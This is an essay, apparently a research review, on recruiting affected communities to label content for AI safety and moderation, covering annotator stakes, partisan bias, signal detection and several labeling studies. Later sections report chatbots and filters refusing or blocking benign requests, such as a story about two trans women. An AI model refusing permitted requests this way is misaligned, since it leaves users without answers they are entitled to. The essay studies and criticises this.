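In *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people from non-profits, government services and international organisations about 14 AI projects with universities, fellowship programmes and companies. Many interviewees had expected a working product, but only two projects had reached deployment, partly because some were still under way.

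The interviewees had contributed much knowledge and work, but the priorities of funders and technical teams often displaced their own. They wanted to join before the partners had decided what to build, to share leadership of the project, and to have training for the people who would use the result. Even when a project fell short, they tended to believe in its potential and value what remained of it. An organisation's willingness to work with a company again is therefore weak evidence that the first project met its needs.

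For *Towards Equitable Community-Industry Collaborations*, Erete, Corbett and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 18 people from non-profits that had worked with technology companies. Participants' experiences of these partnerships depended on differences in culture and working habits, how the partnership was set up, relationships during the project and how it made them feel.

Peer researchers in Vancouver had similar complaints. They supported the approach in principle and thought it led to better questions and more honest answers, but many had bad experiences when researchers applied it superficially. Damon and colleagues recommend that communities develop their own training, support and grievance procedures. Annotators could benefit from something similar, since they may have nobody to complain to except the people who pay them.

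### Is labelling a form of participation?

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation presents exploitative or token involvement as democratic. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Labelling is work, and they argue that people who do it should be able to consent, opt out and be paid. Consultation means occasional advice, which the organisation is free to ignore. Justice requires a long-term partnership for mutual benefit, which they doubt is possible in a company that needs to sell the same product everywhere.

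*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that a company can point to the diversity of the annotators whose labels it uses to align a language model, while paying them little and giving them no influence over the system.

Two surveys suggest this risk is real. Kim and colleagues counted many kinds of involvement, including labour, and found that most of it happened while developers were building datasets or after they had deployed a system. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) counted only projects with a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline workers to influence decisions. In those 131 projects, participation was most common in defining the problem, evaluation and governance, and less common in developing or training models. The surveys differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the complaint that many people supply data without much say over how developers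 use it.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes giving people an enforceable right, rather than an invitation, to take part in decisions about AI in cities, starting when a city commissions or buys a system. It also calls for training and sustained pay, since otherwise only people with spare time and expertise can take part.

Other researchers accept that a community can't have much control over a general-purpose model that millions of other people use. *Participatory AI* (2025) calls this limit a "participatory ceiling" and describes proposals to work around it by involving people in layers built for particular fields. *ONION* (2025) describes a similar scheme, with a general foundation, a layer for each field and a surface layer for specific tasks. For safety labels, trans people might write the codebook for a filter on their own forum, while the underlying model stays the same for everyone.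 That seems more achievable than joint control of the model, but it would not help a trans person who uses an ordinary chatbot.

Critics who accuse a project of participation-washing mainly object to unfairness and dishonesty, but a project can be unfair and dishonest and still get accurate labels. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), American companies in the 1970s and 1980s improved their office technology by involving users in its design, without necessarily benefiting or empowering those users. However, poor treatment can make labels less accurate if it leads annotators to rush or hold back what they know.

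## When does a stake in the outcome distort a label?

An annotator has a stake in a label if she gains or loses depending on how it is used. A trans woman who labels posts to train her own forum's filter has a stake because she will have to read whatever the filter lets through. This gives her a good reason to label carefully, but it could also tempt her to flag posts she merely disagrees with. Nobody could tell from her labels alone whether she had labeled carefully or flagged posts out of disagreement.

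### Four reasons for the same label

Suppose somebody replies to a news story about refugees with "Free swimming lessons for all new arrivals!" Most outsiders consider it a tasteless joke and don't label it harmful. Four refugees all label it harmful, but for different reasons.

| Reason | How the annotator reaches the label | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge | She knows that regulars on this forum use the phrase to celebrate drownings at sea | Outsiders change their labels once someone explains the phrase, and the writer's other posts fit the explanation |
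| Lower threshold | He sees a tasteless joke, as outsiders do, but thinks such jokes are harmful enough to flag | He ranks posts in the same order as outsiders but flags more of them |
| Loyalty | She reads an ambiguous post as hostile because its writer supports a party that wants refugees out | Her label changes when the same words come from someone on her own side |
| Deliberate labelling | He thinks the post is harmless but hopes that more flags will make the forum's owners act | He answers differently when nothing depends on the label, or when he earns money for accuracy |

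An annotator can have several of these reasons at once, and the tests can mislead. For example, changing the speaker is a fair test of loyalty only if the label shouldn't depend on who is speaking. It often should when the text contains reclaimed slurs, as in Dorn and colleagues' study.

In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) separated three possible reasons for a similar dispute between Democrats and Republicans over which false headlines social media companies should remove. The two groups might disagree about what is false (a "fact gap") or about how much false content companies should remove (a "value gap"), or they might want to keep falsehoods that help their own party ("party promotion"). The value gap is a difference in threshold, and party promotion is close to deliberately slanting labels. The fact gap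 could come from differences in knowledge or from party loyalty.

Writing in The Conversation, the researchers report that party promotion mattered much less than people's general preferences about removal. Among Democrats who agreed that the headlines were false, its effect was only 7%. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* reports a similar result from an experiment in which 2,564 people decided whether to remove posts such as Holocaust denial. The partisanship of the account made little or no difference to their decisions, although support for removal differed by party. If the account's partisanship mattered little within each party as well as on average, the parties mainly differ in their thresholds for removal.

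Knowledge and loyalty are harder to separate, because members of a group tend to know more about it and to care about it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes how Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people new identities. In two experiments with 1,411 American Prolific workers, people accepted information more readily if it suited their new identity. They knew no more about the subject than anyone else, so loyalty alone seems to have shifted their judgement. However, they were judging truth, and loyalty may affect judgements of harm differently.

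### Separating skill from caution

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, can separate an annotator's skill from their threshold for flagging posts. It assumes that every post gives an annotator some impression of harm. Harmful posts give a stronger impression on average, but some harmless posts seem worse than some harmful ones. The annotator flags any post whose impression exceeds that threshold.

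Researchers need two figures: the share of harmful posts that an annotator flags (the hit rate) and the share of harmless posts that they flag (the false-alarm rate). The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(90%) is 1.28 and *z*(30%) is −0.52. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

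c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

The first measure, d′, is sensitivity, or how well the annotator tells harmful posts from harmless ones. The second, c, is the threshold for flagging a post, which is negative when the annotator flags readily and positive when they flag reluctantly. The table shows three invented groups.

| Group | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
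|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| B | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | +0.38 |
| C | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

Groups A and B are equally skilled, but B is more cautious. If A's members raised their threshold, they would produce the same rates as B. Group C is more skilled, since it catches as much harm as A with a third of the false alarms.

Simple accuracy would hide this. If 100 posts in 1,000 are harmful, A labels 720 correctly and B labels 880 correctly, so B looks much better. If 500 are harmful, each labels 800 correctly. B scores higher in the first set only because most of the posts are harmless, which favors a labeler who is more reluctant to call a post harmful.

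A loyal annotator's threshold for labeling a post harmful depends on which side the post helps. She might use a threshold of −0.38 for attacks on her own group and +0.38 for attacks by it. These average to zero, which would make her seem neither strict nor lenient, so researchers have to calculate the threshold separately for each side.

All of this requires knowing which posts are harmful. Suppose half are, but nobody knows which. Researchers would see only that A flags 60% of all posts and B flags 40%. Those totals would appear if A flagged 95% of harmful posts and 25% of harmless ones while B flagged 60% and 20%, which would make A far more skilled (a d′ of 2.32 against 1.09). They would also appear if A flagged 80% and 40% while B flagged 75% and 5%, which would make B more skilled by the same margin. Suvarna and colleagues took the affected group's labels as the truth, which makes that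 group the more skilled one by definition.

### Checking labels against what authors say

Stance researchers can sometimes check a label by asking the person who wrote the post what they think. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) used a repeated American survey whose respondents could volunteer their Twitter handles. Five of the paper's authors labelled 1,372 tweets about Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines, written by 1,129 respondents. Two people labelled each tweet, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then compared the labels with the respondents' own survey answers.

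Among people whose survey answers weren't neutral, labels of pro-Trump, anti-mask, anti-vaccine and anti-lockdown matched the survey more than 90% of the time. The opposite labels were less reliable. About 30% of people labelled pro-mask or pro-vaccine had given anti-mask or anti-vaccine answers, and about 25% of those labelled anti-Trump had said they supported him. The mismatched labels consistently made people look more liberal than their survey answers did.

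These percentages depend on whom the researchers sampled. They aimed for equal numbers of supporters, opponents and neutral people, but supporters of masks outnumbered opponents in the survey by more than four to one. By a rough calculation, only about 9% of pro-mask labels would contradict the survey in a sample with those proportions.

The annotators may not have caused the mismatches. Many vaccine tweets were about getting a vaccination, and some of their writers had been reluctant when they took the survey months earlier. But changes of mind can't explain all the mismatches, because two survey answers from the same person matched more often than a tweet and a survey answer did, however much time had passed between them. Joseph and colleagues suggest that people may also hide conservative views on Twitter, where most users lean left. If so, the annotators correctly read tweets that didn't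 reflect their writers' views.

Survey answers are not a perfect standard either. The researchers counted people as neutral on lockdowns if their average answer fell anywhere between strong approval and strong disapproval. Annotators almost never confidently labelled anyone neutral, so they missed nearly all of these people. Some people in this neutral group may have held moderate views that they didn't express in their tweets.

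The study does not compare annotators of different parties. If Democrats and Republicans labelled the same tweets, researchers could use the tweet authors' answers to calculate each group's sensitivity and threshold. This would show whether one group understood the tweets better or was just more inclined to see their authors as opponents.

Annotators' labels can depend on what they know about the writer. In *ConStance* (Joseph, Friedland and colleagues, 2017), crowd workers judged whether the writers of 562 tweets supported Trump or Hillary Clinton. Each tweet appeared in six versions, ranging from the text alone to the text plus the writer's party registration. The majority label was the same in all six versions for only 43% of the tweets. Workers who saw the party agreed with one another more, but some may have based their labels on the party instead of the tweet. Outsiders who are given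 an explanation of a coded phrase may likewise take it as a hint about the expected answer.

There is no equivalent check for harm. Researchers could ask the forum user whether his mention of swimming lessons was a joke about drownings, and an honest answer would settle what he meant. But people can do harm without meaning to. Researchers could instead ask refugees how the post affects them, but these are the people whose labels they want to check. They could also look for consequences such as harassment, but they can rarely trace these to a single post. Signal detection is therefore better at testing whether affected annotators know what a phrase means than whether they use the right threshold for calling a post harmful.

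### What partisan annotators do

Political parties offer the best evidence of how loyalty affects labels, because people readily say which one they support. For *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (Luo, Card and Jurafsky, 2020), 398 American crowd workers labelled 2,050 sentences from news articles. Eight workers judged each sentence, deciding whether it agreed or disagreed that global warming is a serious concern, or was neutral. The researchers estimated the effect of the workers' party with a model that allowed for differences between sentences and between workers.

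Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to label a typical sentence "agree". If the others chose that label for 400 sentences in 1,000, Republicans would choose it for about 420. Luo and colleagues had expected Republicans to choose it more often. Someone who doubts that warming is serious may find even a mild sentence alarmist and so label it "agree". The difference looks more like a lower threshold for that label than an attempt to help the party.

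The effect is also very small. Women were 1.04 times as likely as men to choose "agree", and they have no obvious stake in the answer. Much of the disagreement came from sentences that were unclear out of context, such as "The global warming debate is over", which received all three labels. But the workers also had little to gain, because they were labelling sentences for a research project and their choices would not lead to any article being removed.

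In a Dutch study, *DpgMedia2019*, Yeh, Loni and colleagues (2019) asked newspaper subscribers how partisan they found articles they had read, and collected answers from 3,926 people about 1,536 articles. They found no significant difference between readers on the left, in the centre and on the right. Readers on the extreme right called fewer articles partisan, but they made up only 0.14% of the total.

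This is weak evidence that politics made no difference. Readers chose which articles to rate, mostly from the paper they subscribed to, so people with different politics were often judging different articles. Readers also agreed very little about what was partisan. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18 even after Yeh and colleagues removed unreliable annotators and unclear articles. That much noise could hide a modest effect of politics.

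Strong partisans may even produce better labels. In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2024), 2,380 Americans looked through 80 headlines (30 false news stories, 30 true ones and 20 entertainment items). They flagged any they thought were false or misleading and explained each flag in writing. The researchers scored each person's political motivation by combining how much they disliked the other party, how extreme their opinions were and how much they knew about politics.

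| | Less motivated half | More motivated half |
|---|---|---|
| Total flags | 5,305 | 10,259 |
| Flags on false headlines | 3,265 | 7,896 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 61.5% | 77% |
| Share of false headlines flagged | 9% | 22% |
| Share of other headlines flagged | 3.4% | 4.0% |

The last two rows are estimates from the counts. Sensitivity was about 0.5 for the less motivated half and 1.0 for the more motivated half, whose threshold was also somewhat lower. The more motivated people were also more biased, since a larger share of their flags fell on headlines that hurt their own party. They were both more biased and more accurate because they were especially good at catching the other side's falsehoods.

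Across all participants, whether a headline was true affected flagging much more than which party it suited. The odds of flagging a false headline that suited a participant's own party were 0.79 times the odds for a false headline that didn't. The odds of flagging a true headline that hurt their party were only 0.21 times the odds for a false headline that didn't suit it.

Motivation may not explain this accuracy. The more motivated half knew more about politics by definition. Dislike of the other party also predicted better flagging when the researchers examined it separately, but people who dislike the other party may follow the news more closely. Effort matters too. Almost a third of participants flagged nothing, perhaps because each flag meant more writing. Martel and colleagues also cite an experiment in which paying people for correct answers made their judgements of headlines more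 accurate and less partisan. People therefore seem able to avoid some partisan errors when they have a reason to.

The researchers found a similar pattern on Community Notes, Twitter's system for letting users flag misleading posts and explain what is wrong with them. They had two professional fact-checkers rate 461 flagged tweets from the first half of 2021, and the ratings supported 79.4% of the users' notes. Where the researchers could infer a user's politics, about 83% of flags were on tweets that favoured the other side. About 81% of the flags on opposing tweets were correct, against 71% of flags on tweets that favoured the user's own side. Users with more extreme politics flagged a larger share of opposing tweets, but there was no clear difference in how often they were right.

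Community Notes users also rate one another's notes, and party loyalty seems more damaging there. An earlier study, *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022), examined the system when it was called Birdwatch. Users were more likely to flag posts by the other side, and to rate a note as high quality if someone on their own side had written it. Yet according to MIT Sloan, professional fact-checkers examined 57 tweets, and at least one agreed with the flag on 86% of them. Even when most flags are accurate, rating notes by party could bury good corrections from the other side.

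Volunteers who flag posts also differ from annotators in that they can ignore any post they like. If each party posts 100 falsehoods and a partisan flags 80 of the other side's and 20 of his own side's, every flag is correct. But if he were labelling a dataset, the 80 falsehoods he passed from his own side would be labelled acceptable, and a classifier trained on those labels could learn to accept that party's falsehoods.

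### Labels about wars

Researchers who study wars find it especially hard to recruit annotators who know the subject and don't take a side, and some rely on one person. For *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram*, a single annotator labelled 736 messages, and the labels were used to both train and test a stance classifier. If the annotator favoured one side, the classifier could score well by copying that preference.

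In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Oded (2026) scaled up one person's judgement much further. An annotator familiar with the Israel–Gaza war labelled 1,057 Reddit comments as pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian or undefined. Oded used these labels to refine instructions for GPT-4o mini, which labelled about 38,000 more comments on the war. A smaller classifier trained mainly on the model's labels then sorted 2.7 million comments.

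Background knowledge helps with this material. One comment that Oded gives as an example of a pro-Palestinian stance calls the Israeli army "the IOF", replacing "defence" in its usual name with "occupation". An outsider might take this for a typo, but a person who recognises such terms may also have strong feelings about the people who use them.

The study had only one annotator, so nobody can tell how much those feelings affected the labels. Oded acknowledges that every accuracy figure measures consistency with that person. The classifier labelled 12.9% of the annotator's pro-Israel comments as pro-Palestinian and 6.5% of the pro-Palestinian ones as pro-Israel, but another annotator might have labelled some of these comments as the classifier did.

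This could affect the study's conclusions. A toxicity classifier gave pro-Palestinian comments an average score of 0.71, and pro-Israel comments 0.67. If the annotator was more likely to label angry, ambiguous comments pro-Palestinian, some of this small gap came from the labelling. There is no sign that this happened, but ruling it out would require labels from people with different sympathies. Oded's correction for the classifier's mistakes would not remove such a bias, because it treats the annotator's labels as correct.

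*StanceNakba Shared Task* (2026), which provides English and Arabic posts about the same conflict, describes more safeguards. Its annotators learned standard definitions, someone settled their disagreements, and the organisers tried to balance the number of posts with each label. They accept that cultural and political bias may remain. The person who settles disagreements may also favour one side. Balancing the labels prevents a classifier from doing well by always choosing the same label, but it doesn't show that the posts are labelled correctly.

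Another option is to ask annotators for their opinions. After 12 people had labelled claims in videos for *ViClaim* (2025), the researchers gave them a questionnaire about the topics. Most sided with Ukraine and saw Russia as the aggressor, while their opinions on migration were evenly spread. Researchers could therefore compare how annotators with opposing views on migration labelled the videos, though with only 12 people they could detect only a large difference. On Ukraine, high agreement could come from either a shared view of the war or a shared understanding of the videos.

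### Do outsiders have stakes too?

A project that excluded everyone with a stake would have trouble finding anyone to hire, because people outside the affected community have stakes too. A man who enjoys jokes about immigrants loses something if a filter removes those jokes. Someone whose account was banned by mistake may want moderators to remove less. Others may flag too much because they don't want to seem prejudiced.

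Outsiders' opinions can also end up in tools that many people treat as neutral. Sap and colleagues found that scores from the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, matched the ratings of annotators with certain attitudes and identities more closely than the ratings of other annotators. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports that annotators can be unusually strict or lenient about hate towards groups other than their own. Atheists, for example, tended to underestimate hate towards people with impaired sight or hearing.

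Employers can also give labelers a stake in the outcome. In American courts, each side may hire its own psychologist to assess a defendant. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes research by Murrie and colleagues on "adversarial allegiance", the tendency of these experts to skew scores towards the side that hired them. This happens even with standard assessment instruments, so a detailed codebook may not remove the effect of a stake on labels.

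The experts may be partial without being dishonest. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that being on a team creates loyalty, and that experts may unconsciously give more weight to evidence that helps their side. But much of the research uses records from real cases, which, according to *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, can't show why the experts are partial. Lawyers may instead hire experts who already lean their way. Either could happen in annotation. A campaigning organisation might choose annotators who share its views, and an AI company's contractors might learn that their manager dislikes models that refuse too many requests.

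Philosophers have made a more general case against treating outsiders as neutral. Standpoint theory, a tradition in feminist philosophy, holds that people with less power can come to understand some parts of society better than people with more. A live-in cleaner has to learn how her employers think, but they don't need to know much about her. Standpoint theorists usually add that this understanding takes reflection and often collective effort. On that view, recruiting people by identity alone won't guarantee it.

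In her 1988 essay *Situated Knowledges*, the philosopher and historian of science Donna Haraway called the idea of seeing everything from nowhere a "god trick". She argued that all knowledge comes from a particular position, and that people should be open about theirs. But she warned against romanticising the views of less powerful people, which need critical examination like anyone else's.

Haraway's argument is a good reply to anyone who uses outsiders' labels as the neutral standard and treats every departure as bias, but it doesn't show that all stakes are equally serious. Every judge has opinions about business, but a judge who owns shares in one of the companies in a case should step aside. Similarly, an annotator who would personally benefit from the removal of a particular post has a more worrying stake than one who dislikes rudeness, whether or not the annotator belongs to the group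 the post is about.

### Are targets of abuse like partisans?

The evidence about political parties applies only loosely to people who face abuse. Most of it concerns whether a headline is true or what a sentence supports, not whether a post is harmful. Parties also give their supporters a common goal and set of opinions. Autistic people have neither, and the annotators in Rizvi and colleagues' studies often disagreed about what was anti-autistic.

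Targets of abuse also have more to lose from false alarms than partisans do. A Republican loses little if a filter wrongly removes a Democrat's post, but a filter that treats every slur as abuse also removes posts by targets who have reclaimed the word. A non-binary annotator has reasons to want a filter that catches real hostility and leaves harmless posts alone. This could help explain why affected annotators sometimes flag less than outsiders, though better knowledge or a higher threshold for flagging would also explain it.

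Party evidence becomes more relevant when a safety label covers political opinions, as the "transphobic" label in TIDEs covers approval of laws that restrict trans people's rights. A trans annotator may understand exactly what such a law would do to her, but she also has an interest in defeating it. If a platform used the label to remove posts, it would remove her opponents' arguments. Even if she labels honestly, her interest could affect how she reads an ambiguous post about the law.

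The comparison with stance research is closest when two affected communities are on opposite sides. Many Jewish people hear the slogan "From the river to the sea" as a call to destroy Israel, while many Palestinians hear it as a call for freedom. Annotators from both communities may know its history well, fear the consequences of a wrong label and feel loyal to their own side. If a developer recruited from only one community, the annotators might agree almost perfectly about the slogan, and the high kappa would not show that the other community reads it differently.

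## Do the gains carry over when the labels judge AI outputs and train models?

A stance label describes an existing post. A researcher who misreads a post containing "From the river to the sea" will get a total in a paper slightly wrong. But if an AI developer trains a chatbot on the same misreading, the chatbot may refuse to discuss the slogan, or present one community's reading of it as fact, whenever anyone asks about it.

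Opposite errors can also cancel out in a stance study, but not in a chatbot. If a researcher labels 50 friendly posts hostile and 50 hostile posts friendly, the total number of hostile posts is still right. A filter that made the same mistakes would block 50 friendly posts and let 50 hostile ones through. Researchers who know roughly how often their labels are wrong can correct their totals afterwards, but that doesn't help a person a chatbot has already turned away.

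Wrong safety labels therefore hurt both people injured by harmful answers and people whose legitimate questions go unanswered. The second group may be much larger, because most requests are harmless. For example, if 1,000 requests in a million were harmful and a classifier wrongly blocked 2% of the rest, it would turn away 19,980 legitimate requests to stop at most 1,000 harmful ones. Members of the affected community may get more than their share of these refusals, since they have more reason than most people to ask about the subject.

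Some hazards have no distinct affected community. A dangerous virus, for example, threatens everybody, and a developer needs virologists to judge an AI's answer to a request for help making one. Recruiting from affected communities can therefore improve only part of safety labelling, mainly the labelling of abuse, stereotypes and advice that matters more to some groups than others.

### When refusing to answer is the harm

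Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, surveyed 120 trans and nonbinary people in the United States about language models, then held workshops with 20 experts from the community. Together they produced a taxonomy of harmful chatbot behaviour that includes insults, bad medical advice and refusals. When the researchers asked for a story about two transgender women, one model declined on the grounds that it shouldn't write anything sexually suggestive. Participants worried that refusals like this treat trans people as a taboo subject.

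A company that recruited trans annotators just to flag offensive answers would not learn this, because a refusal contains nothing offensive. The annotators would also have to see refusals and the requests that led to them.

Some of the community's wishes are hard to satisfy together. The experts wanted models to correct users who write slurs, but the taxonomy also counts it as a harm when a model fails to recognise a reclaimed slur. In one real conversation, a user who had been taking oestrogen for half a year said they didn't mind a particular slur, and the model kept reminding them that it was derogatory. To get both cases right, a model has to work out who is speaking, as Dorn and colleagues' annotators did. Survey respondents also disagreed a good deal about how models should handle slurs.

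Other harms appear only across many answers. A story about a thin, white nonbinary character is harmless, but a model that almost never writes about any other kind of nonbinary character reinforces a stereotype. An annotator who judges one story at a time would approve them all, so community members can help more by saying what the whole set of stories should look like. In the survey, 59 of 104 respondents said that a trans character's transition should be the explicit focus less than half the time, and five said more than half.

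### Do disabled people recognise ableism better than models do?

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, tested language models as judges of harm. They collected 200 social media comments and classed 175 as ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. They had 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four language models rate how ableist the comments were, from 1 to 10. Each person rated up to ten comments, and each model rated all 200.

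| Rater | Average for ableist comments | Average for other comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 | 4.92 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 | 3.94 |
| GPT-4 | 7.73 | 2.61 | 5.12 |
| Claude | 8.23 | 3.62 | 4.61 |
| Llama | 7.34 | 3.21 | 4.13 |
| Gemini | 5.49 | 1.78 | 3.71 |

Disabled people rated the ableist comments about a point higher than non-disabled people did, but gave the other comments almost the same score. A lower threshold should have raised both averages, so this looks more like better recognition of ableism. It is some of the clearest evidence in this field for better knowledge. But the researchers found many of the ableist comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had complained about them, so disabled people had in effect already identified those comments as ableist. There were also only 25 other comments, and some were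 as easy to judge as "Reddit is so toxic sometimes!"

Claude rated both kinds of comment higher than disabled people did, which looks like a lower threshold for calling a comment ableist. One commenter explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur and still hurts them. Disabled raters rated this comment 1.33 for ableism, while Claude rated it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A moderation system built on those scores could remove a disabled person's objection to a slur. These models are long out of date. The researchers also gave definitions of ableism to the people but not to the models, which made the comparison a little unfair.

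The researchers also collected toxicity ratings, and the models mostly rated ableist comments as less toxic than disabled people did. Disabled people rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 out of 10 on average, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. Someone who has heard this many times will know why it grates. But whether a well-meant remark deserves nearly the highest score is a question of where to set the threshold, and a platform that removed everything above 9 would remove this remark as it would a threat.

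Another 40 disabled people read the models' explanations of their ratings and often found them vague, clinical or judgemental. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) directly compared AI and human annotations by showing disabled participants one set from GPT-4o and another compiled from the work of 110 disabled people. The participants agreed equally with both but preferred GPT-4o's, which they found more consistent and easier to read, though they valued the emotional depth of the human annotations.

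The human annotators may have been at a disadvantage. Smith and colleagues told them to write like a spell checker, in under 300 characters and without personal examples. These rules excluded much of what participants in Phutane and colleagues' study had wanted more of. GPT-4o also wrote the stories that both the humans and the model annotated. Even so, the result suggests that a model can already supply some common knowledge about ableism, which leaves community members more time for harder cases. One such case was a sentence that a third of participants called ableist, in which a blind character "felt a sense of accomplishment" as her coffee brewed.

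### Harmful to whom?

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate a set of 1,000 AI-generated images made from prompts designed to get around safety measures. Annotators rated how harmful they found an image and how harmful others would find it, on a scale scored from 0 to 4.

| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
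| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |

Every group thought other people would find the images more harmful than they themselves did. If "others" means people like those in the study, they were overestimating, and a filter trained on their guesses about others would be stricter than the annotators wanted for themselves.

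The wording also affected how much identity seemed to matter. Women rated harm to themselves 0.21 points higher than men did, but harm to others only 0.08 points higher. The difference between Black and White annotators fell from 0.39 to 0.19. Developers who recruit people for their first-hand experience may therefore lose much of what that experience adds by asking them to guess how others will react.

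Women gave higher scores than men, and the difference hardly changed when Wang and colleagues removed all 350 sexual or gender-related images. The difference for non-White annotators also hardly changed when the researchers removed 200 images connected with race or nationality. Because the differences remained for images unrelated to the annotators' own group, a lower threshold for harmful images in general seems a more likely explanation than special knowledge of insults to that group.

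### Raters who know the local rules

In some countries, what most residents know may be enough to improve a safety label. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), Parrish, Shinde and colleagues collected 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Each pairs a photo with a short question, both harmless on their own. For example, a user might show a model a photo of an e-cigarette and ask whether to pack it for a trip to Singapore, where possessing one is illegal. Another might show it a photo of a clock and ask whether to give it as a present, when "giving a clock" in Chinese sounds like attending a funeral.

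Regional teams wrote the prompts, and three raters from the relevant country judged each answer in a sample of the models' responses. The raters recorded safety and cultural appropriateness separately. An answer that encourages somebody to give the clock is safe but inappropriate, and with a single label the raters would have had to call it either dangerous or fine.

This knowledge is easier to check than a judgement about whether a remark is demeaning. A developer can look up the law on e-cigarettes or ask any Chinese speaker about clocks. Local raters are less obviously suitable where the country is divided. Sex between men is a crime in Bangladesh and Pakistan. If a gay man there asked a chatbot how to meet a partner, three local raters might call a helpful answer inappropriate. They would be right about the prevailing norm, but he would go without an answer. The affected community is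 gay men there, and a panel chosen by country may not include any.

### Should a chatbot be neutral about trans people?

In late 2023, Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues put questions about trans people from Quora to ChatGPT and Llama. Their paper, *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter* (2025), reports that the models usually gave supportive answers, even to hostile questions. According to Northeastern University's *When asking LLMs questions on trans issues, the answers may surprise you* (2026), the team used 825 questions, and about 12% of the answers were openly transphobic. More often the hostility was subtle. Trans members of the team noticed slights that their cisgender colleagues had missed, but didn't always agree with one another.

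The argument so far rests on knowledge and is plausible, but the researchers also recommend that developers give up "value-neutral" answers, which they believe validate transphobia by presenting all sides. One of them, Michael Ann DeVito, told Northeastern University that chatbots give a false impression of several sides when the science is settled, citing the very high satisfaction rates for gender-affirming procedures. She also objected to answers that describe this evidence and then tell users they have a right to disagree.

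DeVito is right that balance can mislead. If a user asks how many adults regret gender-affirming surgery, an answer that gives a rumour the same weight as a large study is inaccurate, and people with no personal stake can recognise that.

The case is much weaker for questions such as whether trans women should compete in women's sport, or at what age a child should be able to start medical treatment. High patient satisfaction doesn't settle either question. The evidence on treating children is also disputed. The Cass Review, which England's health service commissioned, called it weak in 2024. People who accept the same studies can still disagree about fairness, risk and how much say parents should have. As with laws on trans rights, trans people know about the effects but also have an interest in the answer.

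Critics of the researchers' recommendation can add that a chatbot talks to people of every political persuasion. If a developer lets one affected community choose which side the chatbot takes, other communities will expect the same, and some of them are on opposite sides. A chatbot that takes a side might also fail to persuade anyone. DeVito thinks many people who ask these questions are undecided, and some of them may distrust a chatbot that won't describe the other view.

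Supporters reply that presenting both sides is also a choice, and can be cruel. Participants in Ungless and colleagues' study described chatbots that treated trans people's existence as debatable. It's reasonable to want that to stop, but a chatbot can accept that trans people exist and deserve respect without taking a position on sport.

When Ungless and colleagues asked trans people how models should handle polarising subjects such as access to bathrooms, the most common answer was to present both sides but endorse the pro-trans one. One respondent thought AI should usually be neutral, but made an exception here because they considered the opposing side so misinformed.

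Suppose annotators mark an answer "transphobic" if it misstates the medical evidence, contains a subtle insult, or declines to take a side on trans athletes in sport. A model trained on those labels would become more accurate and more polite, but it would also learn to advocate for one side of contested political questions.

### A classifier that agrees with the ingroup

Suvarna and colleagues also trained classifiers on the ingroup and outgroup ratings they had collected for posts about eight groups. Their best classifier, a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model, was correct on 75.2% of test items, compared with 69.7% for OpenAI's GPT-o4-mini, the best existing system they tried. The researchers take this as support for putting affected communities' views at the centre of content moderation.

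But the test counted the ingroup's labels as the correct answers. The classifier had been trained on 6,153 items with those labels and was tested on another 669, while GPT-o4-mini had been given none of the labels. The classifier should therefore score higher than GPT-o4-mini whether or not the ingroup's labels are right.

Suvarna and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, between copies of the same model trained on different people's labels. The last column is an estimate from their percentages.

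| Labels used for training | Accuracy on ingroup labels | Correct items out of 669 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 430 |
| Outgroup | 72.3% | 484 |
| Majority of ingroup and outgroup together | 74.9% | 501 |
| Ingroup | 75.2% | 503 |

Training on the outgroup's labels produced about three quarters of the improvement, even though the test measured agreement with the ingroup. Most of the gain must therefore have come from learning about this kind of post and this rating scale. Training on the ingroup's labels instead raised the score by another 19 items, some of which could be due to chance. It beat training on everyone's combined labels by about two items.

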